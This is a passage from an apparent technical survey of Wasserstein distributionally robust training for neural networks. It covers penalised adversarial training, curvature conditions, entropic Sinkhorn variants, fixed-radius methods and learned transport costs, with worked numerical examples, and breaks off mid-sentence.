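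One direction of the second equality has an equally short proof. Any Q in the ball has a transport cost $W_p^p$ of at most $\delta^p$, so for any $\lambda \ge 0$, adding $\lambda(\delta^p-W_p^p)$ to its average loss cannot lower that loss. The sum is at most $\lambda\delta^p$ plus the average surrogate, so every such $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It is harder to prove that the best $\lambda$ makes the bound exact.

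The earlier example of four images, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from the nearest error, provides a check on this bound. Take p = 1 and δ = 2, and let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The surrogate of an image at distance d is then 1 − λd, or zero if that is negative. At λ = 1/6 the four surrogates average 1/2 and the term λδ adds 1/3, giving a worst-case error of 5/6, which matches the 16.7% accuracy found before. At λ = 1/3 the bound is 11/12, which is valid but loose. The best λ is 1/6 because the penalty for moving the fourth image to its nearest error, 6λ, then equals the loss gained, 1. The fourth image is the one for which the radius lets the adversary move only part of the probability mass.

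### Training with a fixed penalty

Sinha and colleagues fix λ at a value the user picks, instead of minimising over it, and train the network on the average surrogate. With p = 2 and the Euclidean norm, which they use in their experiments, one iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a training example (x, y).
2. Start at x′ = x and climb the penalised loss by gradient ascent, repeating $x'\leftarrow x'+\eta\,\big(\nabla_xL(\theta;x',y)-2\lambda(x'-x)\big)$ with a small step size η. Call the end point $\hat x$.
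3. Update the network with an ordinary gradient step at that point, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta;\hat x,y)$, where α is the learning rate. If the parameters must stay in some set, project them back into it.

In the second step, the term −2λ(x′ − x) pulls the image back toward x, more strongly the further it has moved, whereas PGD sets a hard limit on how far the image can move.

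The third step treats $\hat x$ as a constant, although it depends on θ. This is valid at an exact maximum, because a small shift in $\hat x$ there does not change the penalised loss to first order, and the transport cost term does not contain θ. The experiments used 15 ascent steps, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

### How large the penalty must be

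Gradient ascent finds the best destination reliably if the penalised loss has a single peak. Suppose the curvature of the loss in the input never exceeds C in any direction. (Papers usually write this bound as L, which here denotes the loss.) The squared distance $\|x'-x\|_2^2$ has curvature 2 in every direction, so the curvature of the penalised loss is at most

$$C-2\lambda.$$

This is negative when λ > C/2. The penalised loss is then strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It has exactly one maximum, and each ascent step shrinks the distance to it by a constant factor.

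Sinha and colleagues state the condition as λ ≥ C because their theorem covers any cost whose curvature is at least 1, such as half the squared distance. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use the full squared distance, which has twice the curvature of half the squared distance, so their condition is λ ≥ C/2.

Above the threshold, training converges to a stationary point of the robust objective at the same rate as ordinary training of a nonconvex model. More iterations do not remove the error from an inexact second step, but that error is proportional to the inexactness.

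ReLU networks have no finite C because their loss has kinks. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst input perturbation for such a network is NP-hard. They instead use exponential linear units (ELUs), which have a smooth bend where ReLU has a kink.

### A one-dimensional case

Let the input be a single number, and let the loss after a movement u be $L_0+gu+\tfrac a2u^2$, with slope g and curvature a at the training example. The adversary maximises $gu+\tfrac a2u^2-\lambda u^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

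$$u=\frac{g}{2\lambda-a},$$

which is a maximum only if λ > a/2. For g = a = 1 the threshold is 0.5. A penalty of 3 gives a movement of 0.2, a penalty of 1 gives 1, and a penalty of 0.75 gives 2. At 0.5 or below, the gain outruns the price at every distance and the adversary never stops. The movement is thus very sensitive to λ near the threshold and quite insensitive far above it.

### The achieved radius and the certificate

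Once the network has been through training with some λ, one can measure how far the adversary moved the data. For the squared Euclidean cost the achieved radius is

$$\hat\delta=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\hat x_i-x_i\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The average surrogate equals the average loss at the moved points minus $\lambda\hat\delta^2$. Adding $\lambda\hat\delta^2$ back gives the duality bound at radius $\hat\delta$, so the moved dataset is the worst distribution in the ball of that radius. A user who fixes $\lambda$ therefore solves a problem with a hard limit of $\hat\delta$ on the radius, but learns the value of $\hat\delta$ only afterwards.

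For other radii the same quantities still give a bound. Sinha and colleagues extend it from the training sample to the true distribution P. For bounded losses, with high probability and for all δ and λ at once,

$$\sup_{W_2(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\ \le\ \lambda\delta^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(\theta;x_i,y_i)+e_n,$$

where $e_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. They call the right-hand side a certificate. In the one-dimensional case with g = a = λ = 1, and with every example alike, the worst-case rise in loss is δ + δ²/2 and the certificate without $e_n$ allows a rise of δ² + 1/2. Both equal 1.5 at the achieved radius of 1. At δ = 0.5 the true rise is 0.625 and the certificate allows 0.75, and at δ = 2 the figures are 4 and 4.5.

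The error term $e_n$ grows with the complexity of the network. The researchers concede that it may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they omit it from their plots. As an alternative, they compute the bound on a test set. Duality then holds with no error term, but the result covers only distributions near those test examples.

The certificate bounds the average loss, and with cross-entropy this also gives a bound on the error rate. When the network misclassifies an example, it assigns the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the certificate is 0.1, the network's error rate is at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, on every distribution in the ball.

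The surrogate gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss only if it uses the true maximum. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed surrogate is too small and may lie below the real worst case. When the penalty is below the curvature threshold, gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, so the computed value is not a valid certificate.

### A fixed penalty does not fix a radius

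Training is supposed to make the loss less sensitive to the input, which means that the slope g falls. Suppose it falls from 1 to 0.25 while the curvature stays at 1:

| Penalty λ | Movement at g = 1 | Movement at g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 |

Each movement drops to a quarter of its previous size. With λ fixed, the adversary weakens as the network improves. To keep the movement at 1, the user would have to lower λ from 1 to 0.625. A per-example adversary with a fixed ε does not weaken in this way, because it can still move each example by the full ε however flat the loss becomes.

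Two architectures trained at the same λ can also end with quite different slopes, and so with different achieved radii. Comparing methods at equal λ therefore does not compare them at equal adversary strength. Sinha and colleagues trained their own network first, measured its achieved radius, and used that as the ε for the per-example methods they compared it with.

### A dilemma for strong adversaries

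The condition λ > C/2 severely limits how far the adversary can move any input. At the maximum of the penalised loss, the gradient of the loss balances the gradient of the penalty, so the input moves a distance of $\|\nabla_xL(\theta;\hat x,y)\|_2/(2\lambda)$. If the gradient norm of the loss is at most K, then λ > C/2 keeps this distance below K/C.

The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-10x})$, used earlier to show how the first-order formula fails, has K = 10 and C = 25. The guarantee therefore holds only for penalties above 12.5, and with such a penalty no example can move by more than 0.4. The example at x = 1 moves by only about 0.00002 because the loss is almost flat there, so training against this adversary is effectively the same as ordinary training.

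A lower penalty creates the opposite problem. At λ = 1, the adversary's best destination is x′ = −4, where the loss of 40 exceeds the transport cost of 25 by 15. But gradient ascent from x = 1 stops at a tiny local peak after moving about 0.0002, which makes the example look nearly impossible to attack.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe this dilemma for networks in general. A penalty large enough for the guarantee pulls the perturbed images back to the originals, but lowering it enough to get a useful adversary makes the inner problem nonconvex. The threshold is also hard to find. Even the largest slope K is NP-hard to compute, loose upper bounds on it are on the order of a million for the image classifier AlexNet, and bounding the curvature is generally no easier.

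Some evidence suggests that the conflict is milder for small networks. Sinha and colleagues trained an ELU network on MNIST at λ ≈ 0.37 and report that the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. They suggest checking for strong concavity approximately, by computing second derivatives at each training example, but this check can miss distant peaks. In the logistic case at λ = 1, the curvature of the loss at the example is 0.0045, far below the penalty's 2, so the example passes even though a much higher peak lies at a distance of 5. Sinha and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic like any other once the penalty is small.

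### Sharing destinations across a batch

If the inner problem has many local maxima, one can at least stop the adversary from making avoidable mistakes. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found one by looking at all the movements together. Suppose the adversary sends example 1 to point A and example 2 to point B, but swapping the destinations would reduce the total squared distance. The swap leaves the perturbed dataset and its average loss unchanged but lowers the transport cost, so the original plan cannot have been optimal.

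A plan that no reshuffling of destinations can make cheaper is called cyclically monotone, and every optimal adversary must have this property. The researchers measure violations by the Monge gap, which is the average squared distance the adversary moved the examples minus the squared Wasserstein distance between the old and new datasets. A plan with Monge gap M falls short of the best penalised loss by at least λM. (With labels fixed, a swap preserves the dataset only if both examples belong to the same class.)

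Their example has two points in the plane, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and a loss with a lower hill on the right and a higher one on the left. At λ = 3, gradient ascent takes the first point to (2.17, 1.98) on the lower hill and the second to (−3.96, −2.00) on the higher one, so the points switch sides. The squared distances they move add up to 36.6, and swapping their destinations would reduce the sum to 28.0.

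The first point can achieve a still higher net gain by moving to the second point's destination. There the loss is 468 and the transport penalty is 53, for a net gain of 415. At its own destination, the loss is 159 and the penalty is 33, for a net gain of 126. Gradient ascent missed the better destination because it started on a slope leading to a lower local maximum.

Multi-start particle ascent, the first of the two remedies in the paper, makes such jumps possible. It keeps a pool of the current perturbed points for a batch of examples. In each round, it assigns each example the point in the pool with the highest loss after subtracting the transport cost from that example, then runs gradient ascent from there. A final reassignment guarantees that the result is cyclically monotone on the batch. The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 256 and three rounds of ten ascent steps. Each reassignment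 compares every example with every candidate, which is about 65,000 pairs per batch.

For any positive λ, the method provably gets as close as desired to the true maximum, with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows. However, the required batch size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the guarantee isn't useful for images with 3,072 pixel values. With a small batch, the first round of picking can even hurt by moving an example away from a starting point that would have led to a better peak.

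### A transport map from a convex network

The second remedy makes cyclical monotonicity automatic. By a theorem of convex analysis, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or a subgradient, where the function has kinks). Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore train a second network ψ whose scalar output is convex in its input, and the adversary moves each image x to $\nabla\psi(x)$. ψ is convex because the weights connecting one hidden layer to the next are positive and the activation functions are convex and never decrease.

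Each round of training takes several ascent steps on the adversary's parameters to increase the average penalised loss, then one descent step on the classifier's parameters using the images the adversary has moved. Unlike the batch method, this yields an explicit map that one can apply to new images. The map starts close to the identity, so it barely changes the images at first.

Cyclical monotonicity is necessary for an optimal adversary but not sufficient. For example, the identity map is cyclically monotone, but it leaves every input unchanged. The researchers also prove that, in one dimension, plain gradient ascent with small enough steps is always cyclically monotone. In the logistic case above, gradient ascent therefore has no Monge gap but still misses the best destination by a distance of 5.

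Their measurements support this. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 30, the Monge gap of independent gradient ascent was about 0.0008. Removing it by swapping destinations would raise the adversary's average penalised loss by only 30 × 0.0008, or 0.024. Any larger benefit from the two methods probably comes mostly from finding higher peaks, not from lower transport cost.

Both methods are slower than the original algorithm. In the same experiments, the batch method took 2.7 times as long as independent ascent, and the convex network took 3.1 times as long. Independent ascent took twice as long as per-example training.

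### Adversaries that choose at random

Another response to multiple peaks is to give up on finding the highest one and spread each image's mass over many destinations. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost. The term makes concentrated transport plans more expensive than diffuse ones, and a weight κ controls its strength. In the penalised problem with squared Euclidean cost, the worst-case distribution moves x to a random x′ with density proportional to

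$$\exp\left(\frac{L(\theta;x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2}{\lambda\kappa}\right).$$

Most of the mass goes to high peaks and some goes to lower ones. As κ tends to zero, all the mass moves to the highest peak, which gives the ordinary Wasserstein adversary.

Duality now gives a soft maximum in place of the hard one. Up to a constant, the surrogate becomes

$$\lambda\kappa\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N(x,\,\kappa I/2)}\big[\exp\big(L(\theta;x',y)/(\lambda\kappa)\big)\big],$$

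where the expectation runs over Gaussian noise added to the image. No inner search is necessary, but the logarithm causes trouble. With a finite number of noisy copies, the logarithm of their average is too low on average, so the gradient is biased. The bias gets worse as κ shrinks. At λ = 5 and κ = 0.05, a copy whose loss is higher by 1 counts 55 times as much as another, and at κ = 0.005 it counts about 10¹⁷ times as much, so a single lucky copy determines the estimate. Wang and colleagues developed a stochastic mirror descent algorithm that tolerates biased gradients and needs almost as few samples as ordinary training. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried an estimator of this kind on raw CIFAR-10 images, its variance was so high that they switched to drawing samples from the worst-case distribution directly.

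Direct sampling is the subject of Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their simplest sampler adds noise to each ascent step:

$$x'\leftarrow x'+\eta\big(\nabla_xL(\theta;x',y)-2\lambda(x'-x)\big)+\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\kappa}\;\xi,$$

where ξ is a standard Gaussian vector. At κ = 0 this is the inner step of Sinha's algorithm. The noise can shake a point off a low peak, though it may take very long to cross a deep valley. A second sampler therefore keeps several points per image and adds a birth-death step, which shifts weight from points with a low penalised loss to points with a high one. Weight can then pass from one peak to another without any point crossing the valley between them.

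The theory behind the noisy sampler assumes a log-Sobolev inequality instead of strong concavity. The inequality allows several peaks, but the running time depends on a constant in it that Xu and Zhu describe as problematic in high dimensions. The samplers are also slow. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, the two entropic methods took almost five times as long as independent ascent.

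Entropy also affects the radius, because the worst-case distribution adds Gaussian noise of variance κ/2 to every pixel value even when the loss is flat. For a CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1, κ = 0.05 gives noise with a typical l2 length of 8.8, compared with the usual attack budget of 0.5. Xu and Zhu use this κ on CIFAR-10 at the equivalent of λ = 5. Unless their inputs are on a very different scale, most of the distance their images move comes from random noise, and the achieved radius for such a method is a poor measure of how adversarial the perturbations are. Getting a particular radius requires setting κ and λ together.

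Some methods also recover the worst-case distribution alongside the trained model, which is useful for generating stress tests. In *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang (2025) notes that the dual methods yield this distribution only indirectly and that their analyses often assume a bounded loss, whereas cross-entropy is unbounded. Wang treats finding the distribution as a separate inner problem and solves it by sampling, with convergence guarantees.

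### Training at a fixed radius

A user who wants a specific radius $\delta$ can in principle adjust the penalty λ during training. The derivative of the duality bound with respect to λ is $\delta^2-\hat\delta^2$, so the user would lower λ when the achieved radius $\hat\delta$ is below the target and raise it when $\hat\delta$ is above. This is difficult because $\hat\delta$ is an average over the whole training set, while each training step uses only one batch.

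The same difficulty arises without a penalty. In 2025 Bai and colleagues set out to train at order 2 with the l∞ ground norm and a fixed δ of 8/255. Their method relies on the first-order formula, by which the adversary should move each image in proportion to the size of its gradient. Let $s_i$ be the l1 norm of the gradient at image i, and let Υ be the root mean square of the $s_i$ over the training set. The attack takes 20 steps, and in each one image i moves by

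$$\frac{\delta}{20}\cdot\frac{s_i}{\Upsilon}$$

in the direction of the gradient's sign. A projection then brings the dataset back into the ball if the movements add up to too much.

Both Υ and the projection depend on every image. Whether the adversary can move one image by 12/255 and stay within the Wasserstein ball depends on how far it moves all the others, including those outside the current batch. Υ also changes whenever the network does, so an exact calculation would require a full pass through the training set for each update.

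One might simply give every batch the full radius δ. The perturbed dataset would stay within the ball, but the adversary could no longer take budget from a batch of safe images and spend it on a batch of vulnerable ones. With batches of a single image, this would be per-example training at ε = δ. Bai and colleagues give each batch B its own radius instead,

$$\delta_B=\delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

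where $\Upsilon_B$ is the root mean square over the batch. Suppose there are two batches with $\Upsilon_B$ equal to 1 and 3. Then Υ is √5, and for δ = 8/255 the batches receive radii of 3.6/255 and 10.7/255. The squares of these radii average to δ², as the order-2 ball requires.

To estimate Υ, the algorithm draws a random 10% of the training set before each batch and updates a moving average. It then attacks the batch at radius $\delta_B$ and updates the network. If the network did not change between batches, the batch attacks would together form a permissible attack on the whole dataset. Because it does change, the total only approximates δ. Estimating Υ also adds a lot of computation, since 10% of the 40,000 training images means 4,000 extra gradients per batch.

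The attack and the network update use different losses. For the attack, the researchers chose a loss that is zero once the network misclassifies an image, so the adversary does not use its budget on images that are already misclassified. That loss would be useless for updating the network because it is flat on the images the network needs to correct, so the update uses cross-entropy. The update adds the loss on clean images to a term, weighted six times as heavily, that penalises different predictions for an image and its perturbed version. This follows TRADES, an established method of per-example training.

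Bai and colleagues use the algorithm to fine-tune networks that already withstand per-example attacks. They either randomise the last layer or add a little noise to all the weights, then train for up to 20 epochs. They leave training from scratch against both kinds of adversary to future work because of the computation required.

### An exact solution for shallow networks

Every method so far approximates the worst case or restricts the adversary, but some models have an exact solution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that if the loss is convex in the data, the data can take any real values and p = 1, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus δ times the steepest slope of the loss. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (Pallage and Lesage-Landry, 2024) applies the result to ReLU networks with one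 hidden layer.

Convex training methods build on a 2020 result by Pilanci and Ergen. A ReLU neuron is either active or inactive on each training example, and if this pattern is fixed, the neuron's output is linear in its weights. A finite training set allows only finitely many patterns. Giving each pattern its own weights, and constraining those weights to produce the pattern, therefore yields a convex problem with the same optimum as the original if the network is wide enough. There are usually too many patterns to list, so practitioners generate P of them at random.

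Pallage and Lesage-Landry rewrite this problem as linear regression on expanded inputs. The expanded input $\hat x$ contains a copy of x for each pattern in which x is active and a block of zeros for each of the others, and the whole list appears twice, once for neurons that raise the output and once for those that lower it. With absolute error as the loss, robust training becomes

$$\min_\beta\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\big|\langle\beta,(\hat x_j,y_j)\rangle\big|+\delta\|\beta\|_*,$$

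subject to the constraints on the patterns, where β collects the weights and a final entry of −1 for the outcome y. An l1 ground norm puts a penalty on the largest weight and an l2 ground norm on the Euclidean length. A standard convex solver finds the global optimum. The user sets only the maximum number of neurons and δ, which here really is a hard limit.

However, that limit applies in the expanded space, so δ does not correspond to a fixed distance between raw inputs. If x is active in k patterns and moves by v without switching any pattern on or off, all 2k copies move, so the distance in the l1 norm is 2k times the length of v. With 100 patterns, half of them active, a δ of 1 permits such movements only up to 0.01. A tiny change in x that switches a pattern on or off adds or removes whole copies and may land far outside the ball. The ball also contains points whose copies of x disagree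 with one another, which no real input could produce. The outcome y can also move at a finite transport cost, unlike the labels in image classification.

The method is also limited in scale. The paper's applications, such as predicting the hourly energy use of buildings in Montréal, required fewer than 300 neurons and 3,000 examples. With 100 activation patterns, each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would need an expanded input of 614,400 numbers. The optimum is exact only for the activation patterns included in the random draw. The robust formulation covers single-output regression but not classification.

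## Can the transport cost be fitted to the data or the task?

The training methods above accept many ground costs, but most of the experiments used a plain norm of the change in the input, which measures the change's size but not its meaning. Brightening every pixel of a 28-by-28 MNIST digit by 0.1 moves the image by 2.8 in the l2 norm. Turning eight black pixels white moves it by about the same distance, and can close a gap in a stroke so that the image shows a different digit. The network's prediction should change only in the second case, yet any l2 ball large enough to include the second image also includes the first.

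Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* that, with equal transport costs for all inputs, a Wasserstein ball has to be very large to contain the shifts that occur in practice, and it then also contains many that never occur. A classifier trained against all of them may give every class the same probability. Their simplest demonstration is a linear regression on two inputs. One input affects the outcome in the same way everywhere. The other depends on the outcome, and the strength of this dependence is 1 for 180 training examples, −0.1 for the other 20, and anywhere from −2 to 2 at test time. As the radius grew, training with equal transport costs shrank both regression coefficients. Its error varied less between test settings than that of ordinary training, but was much higher on average.

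### Weights learned from similar and dissimilar pairs

Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let the data set the prices. They use the Mahalanobis distance

$$d_A(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^\top A\,(x-x')},$$

where A is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and keep the infinite price on label changes. If A is diagonal, its j-th entry is the price of a squared movement in input j. Off-diagonal entries can make it cheap to raise two inputs together and expensive to raise one alone. Since $d_A(x,x')=\|A^{1/2}(x-x')\|_2$, this is the Euclidean cost after a linear change of inputs, so the duality results and algorithms for the Euclidean cost carry over. Anyone who standardises the inputs, dividing each by its standard deviation, has already chosen a set of weights.

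To fit A, Blanchet and colleagues borrow a method from metric learning. It takes a set $\mathcal M$ of pairs that should be close and a set $\mathcal N$ of pairs that should be far apart, and solves

$$\min_{A\succeq0}\ \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal M}d_A^2(x_i,x_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal N}d_A^2(x_i,x_j)\ge1.$$

In the experiments, two nearby examples go into $\mathcal M$ if they share a label and into $\mathcal N$ if they do not. The transport cost becomes low for differences that are common within a class and high for differences that separate the classes, so the adversary uses most of its budget on variation that has little to do with the label.

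With squares in both sums, the problem always has an optimal A that assigns a cost to movement in only one direction. The ball would then contain arbitrarily large changes. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to A gives movement in every direction a positive cost.

For linear models, the learned prices appear in the penalty upside down. The formulas given earlier for linear regression at order 2 and logistic regression at order 1 still hold, with the dual norm of the coefficients now equal to

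$$\|\beta\|_*=\sqrt{\beta^\top A^{-1}\beta}.$$

For linear regression, Blanchet and colleagues bound the average squared distance, so their δ is the square of the one used here. The lower an input's transport cost, the larger the penalty on its coefficient, and a cost near zero pushes the coefficient towards zero.

Blanchet and colleagues tested logistic regression on six datasets from the UCI repository, with 20 to 150 training examples and 200 random splits of each. The learned cost gave a lower test loss than l1-regularised logistic regression on all six and higher accuracy on four. On a dataset with 30 inputs and 80 training examples, the learned cost gave 73.3% accuracy, compared with 64.6% with the l1 penalty and 70.1% with no penalty. Applying the learned distance to quadratic functions of the inputs, rather than to the inputs themselves, helped slightly more. But an l1 penalty corresponds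 to an l∞ ground norm, and the comparison did not include a Euclidean cost with equal weights, so some of the gain may come from the change of norm rather than from learning the weights.

### The same budget under two sets of weights

Suppose a linear model has two inputs, and its loss rises by $\beta_1u_1+\beta_2u_2$ when the adversary moves the inputs by $u=(u_1,u_2)$. Let β = (1, 2) and δ = 1. If the transport cost weights both inputs equally, the adversary must keep $u_1^2+u_2^2\le1$. The loss rises most when $u$ points in the same direction as β, so the adversary changes the second input twice as much as the first, and the loss rises by √5 ≈ 2.24.

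Now let the weights be 1 and 9, so the limit is $u_1^2+9u_2^2\le1$. The adversary can move the first input alone by at most 1, or the second alone by at most 1/3. Its best move is proportional to $A^{-1}\beta=(1,\,2/9)$, which changes the first input 4.5 times as much as the second. The loss rises by √(1 + 4/9), about 1.20.

| Weights | Best move against β = (1, 2) | Penalty on β = (1, 2) | Penalty on β = (2, 1) |
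|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 1 and 9 | (0.83, 0.18) | 1.20 | 2.03 |

If the two models in the table fit the data equally well, equal weights give no reason to choose between them, but the weights of 1 and 9 favour the model that relies on the second input.

Both penalties are lower in the second row because the weighted ball is smaller as well as differently shaped. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if no weight is below 1 and at least one is above it, the weighted ball lies inside the unweighted ball of the same radius. Comparing the costs at equal δ therefore mixes the effect of the weights with that of a weaker adversary, so a fair test tunes δ separately for each cost.

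### Prior knowledge and learned representations

The expensive directions can also come from outside the training set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that someone has already fitted a linear predictor with coefficients t to a larger, related dataset, for instance health records from the whole population. They add a surcharge s on movements that change the old predictor's output:

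$$c(x,x')=\|x-x'\|_2^2+s\,\langle t,x-x'\rangle^2.$$

The weights of 1 and 9 are an example, with t = (0, 1) and s = 8.

With an infinite surcharge, the adversary cannot change the old prediction at all. The penalty on the new model becomes

$$\delta\,\min_k\|\beta-k\,t\|_2,$$

which pulls β towards the line through t, whereas the usual penalty pulls it towards zero. Because training also chooses the multiple k, only the direction of t matters, and an old predictor with the wrong scale or even the wrong sign does no harm. A finite surcharge brings back a mild pull towards zero along that line. In simulated classification with 150 inputs and only 20 training examples, the infinite surcharge beat a competing transfer-learning method by up to 2% in accuracy. Both did much better than a plain Wasserstein ball.

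*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Si and Liu, 2026) extends the idea to several directions $t_1,\dots,t_m$, each with its own surcharge $s_j$. The directions might be the main axes of variation in a large unlabelled sample, or predictors fitted to other datasets. Cross-validation sets the surcharges, so a misleading direction can receive a low one. In simulations with 50 inputs and many candidate directions, some uninformative, the method's average error on shifted populations was 25.7% below that of a plain Wasserstein ball and 16.0% below that of the best competing method. The method was also used to predict nine protein markers on human bone marrow cells from the activity of 400 genes. Training and validation used 360 cells, and the directions were learned from four other batches. For more than half of the markers, the share of variance explained was more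 than 0.1 higher than with a plain ball.

All of these models are linear, and so are the representations.

### Making stable inputs expensive to move

Liu and colleagues do not need a prior predictor, but they do need training data from several environments, such as different periods or places. They illustrate the idea with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The bird determines the label in every environment, while the background only tends to go with it. The adversary should therefore find it cheap to change the background and expensive to change the bird. Their cost is

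$$c_w(x,x')=\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j-x'_j)^2,\qquad w_j\ge1,$$

with the smallest weight fixed at 1. Because the weights enter squared, a price of 9 corresponds to w = 3.

Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the weights fixed and trains the model with a penalty λ, as Sinha and colleagues do. The second adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the environments plus a multiple of the largest difference in loss between any two environments. To find the gradient for the second step, the algorithm computes how changing the weights would alter the perturbed examples, and how those examples would alter the model.

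One simulation had five stable inputs and five whose link to the outcome weakened from one environment to the next. In the most distant test environment, the error was 0.82 for ordinary training, 0.46 for a Wasserstein ball with learned weights and 1.17 for one with equal weights, which was therefore worse than no robustness at all. In the first training environment, however, the learned weights had a higher error than ordinary training, at 0.32 compared with 0.28. The pattern was similar for house prices. When trained on houses built from 1900 to 1920, the learned-weight method had the lowest average error over six building periods, but did worse than the equal-weight ball on houses from the first two.

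The evidence closest to deep learning comes from coloured MNIST digits, where the correlation between colour and label in training is reversed in testing. A convolutional network first turned each image into 128 features, and the robust training perturbed these features rather than the pixels. Test accuracy was 57% with learned weights in the transport cost, 48% with equal weights and 8.5% for an ordinary network, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had flipped a fifth of the labels, so a classifier that used shape alone could reach about 80%. The learned weights achieved only a small part of that possible gain over guessing. Liu and colleagues leave joint learning of the representation and the weights to future work.

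### From linear models to networks

Putting a Mahalanobis cost into the training of a network takes one change to the inner step of Sinha's algorithm:

$$x'\leftarrow x'+\eta\big(\nabla_xL(\theta;x',y)-2\lambda A(x'-x)\big).$$

For a large λ, the adversary moves an image by about $A^{-1}g/(2\lambda)$, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and this raises the loss by about $g^\top A^{-1}g/(2\lambda)$. The exact penalties above do not apply here, because they depend on the model being linear.

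Finding a good A is harder. For CIFAR-10 images, A has 4.7 million distinct entries. The method of Blanchet and colleagues also picks its pairs by nearest neighbours, which for raw images relies on the pixel distance that the learned cost is meant to replace. The recent work that fits directions or surcharges to outside data uses only linear models. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2026, but they kept the plain squared Euclidean cost.

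### Distances in a network's feature space

A network already computes a representation of its own, and in 2018 researchers used it to define the cost. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, wanted a network trained on one kind of image to work on others, such as street scenes in different weather. They measured distance in the last hidden layer, whose output for image x is h(x):

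$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1[y\ne y'].$$

When the transport cost is measured between learned features, the adversary can change the pixels a lot, for example by colouring a grey image, as long as the features stay similar. Volpi and colleagues relied on earlier findings that distances between learned features tend to match differences in what images show. Their algorithm alternates between ordinary training and rounds in which it perturbs the images by gradient ascent and adds the results to the training set.

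They trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other sets of digits. The feature cost did better than a pixel cost on unfamiliar kinds of image, and the method beat ordinary training on three of the four sets at every λ they tried. Accuracy fell on the fourth, USPS, which closely resembles MNIST. On synthetic street scenes the method mostly helped, and always did when the training images showed night. Nobody can tune λ on the target images, because they are unknown during training. For the digits, they therefore trained several networks with different values of λ and used the most confident one for each test image.

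Two follow-up papers, *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) and *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021), argued that the feature cost keeps the images too close to the originals. Both kept the cost but added a term that encourages larger moves. This term is computed with a Wasserstein autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

The feature cost also changes as the network trains. Multiplying the last hidden layer's output by 10 and dividing the weights that follow it by 10 leaves every prediction the same but raises every transport cost a hundredfold. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the features.

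There is a more serious difficulty for anyone worried about attacks. Volpi and colleagues show that, for a large λ and a network that can produce every feature vector, the adversary adds a penalty roughly proportional to

$$\frac1\lambda\Big\|v_y-\sum_j p_j v_j\Big\|_2^2,$$

where $v_j$ holds the last layer's weights for class j and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of that class. How fast the features change with the pixels does not enter. Two networks can agree on all the training images and share the same last layer, while a pixel change of 0.01 moves the features of one as far as a change of 1 moves those of the other. They receive the same penalty, although the first is far easier to attack.

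### A price for changing labels

An infinite price on label changes assumes that the training labels are right. If some are wrong, the user can set a finite price b:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|_r+b\cdot\mathbf 1[y\neq y'].$$

At order 1, an adversary that uses its whole budget on labels can change a fraction δ/b of them. With δ = 0.1 and b = 2, that is 5%. A user who roughly knows the label error rate can set b accordingly, or choose it by cross-validation.

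In two-class logistic regression, the adversary first changes the labels of the examples that the model classifies most confidently, so training discourages extreme confidence. Let $m=y\langle\beta,x\rangle$ be the margin of a correctly classified example, with $y$ equal to 1 or −1. Changing its label raises the loss by exactly $m$ and has a transport cost of $b$. Moving inputs raises the loss by at most $\|\beta\|_*$ per unit of distance. Changing the label therefore raises the loss more per unit of transport cost when $m/\|\beta\|_*>b$, that is, when the example lies further than $b$ from the decision boundary.

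Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, allow inputs and labels to shift together. They also replace the radius with a target. The user names a tolerable average loss T, and training looks for the smallest k such that

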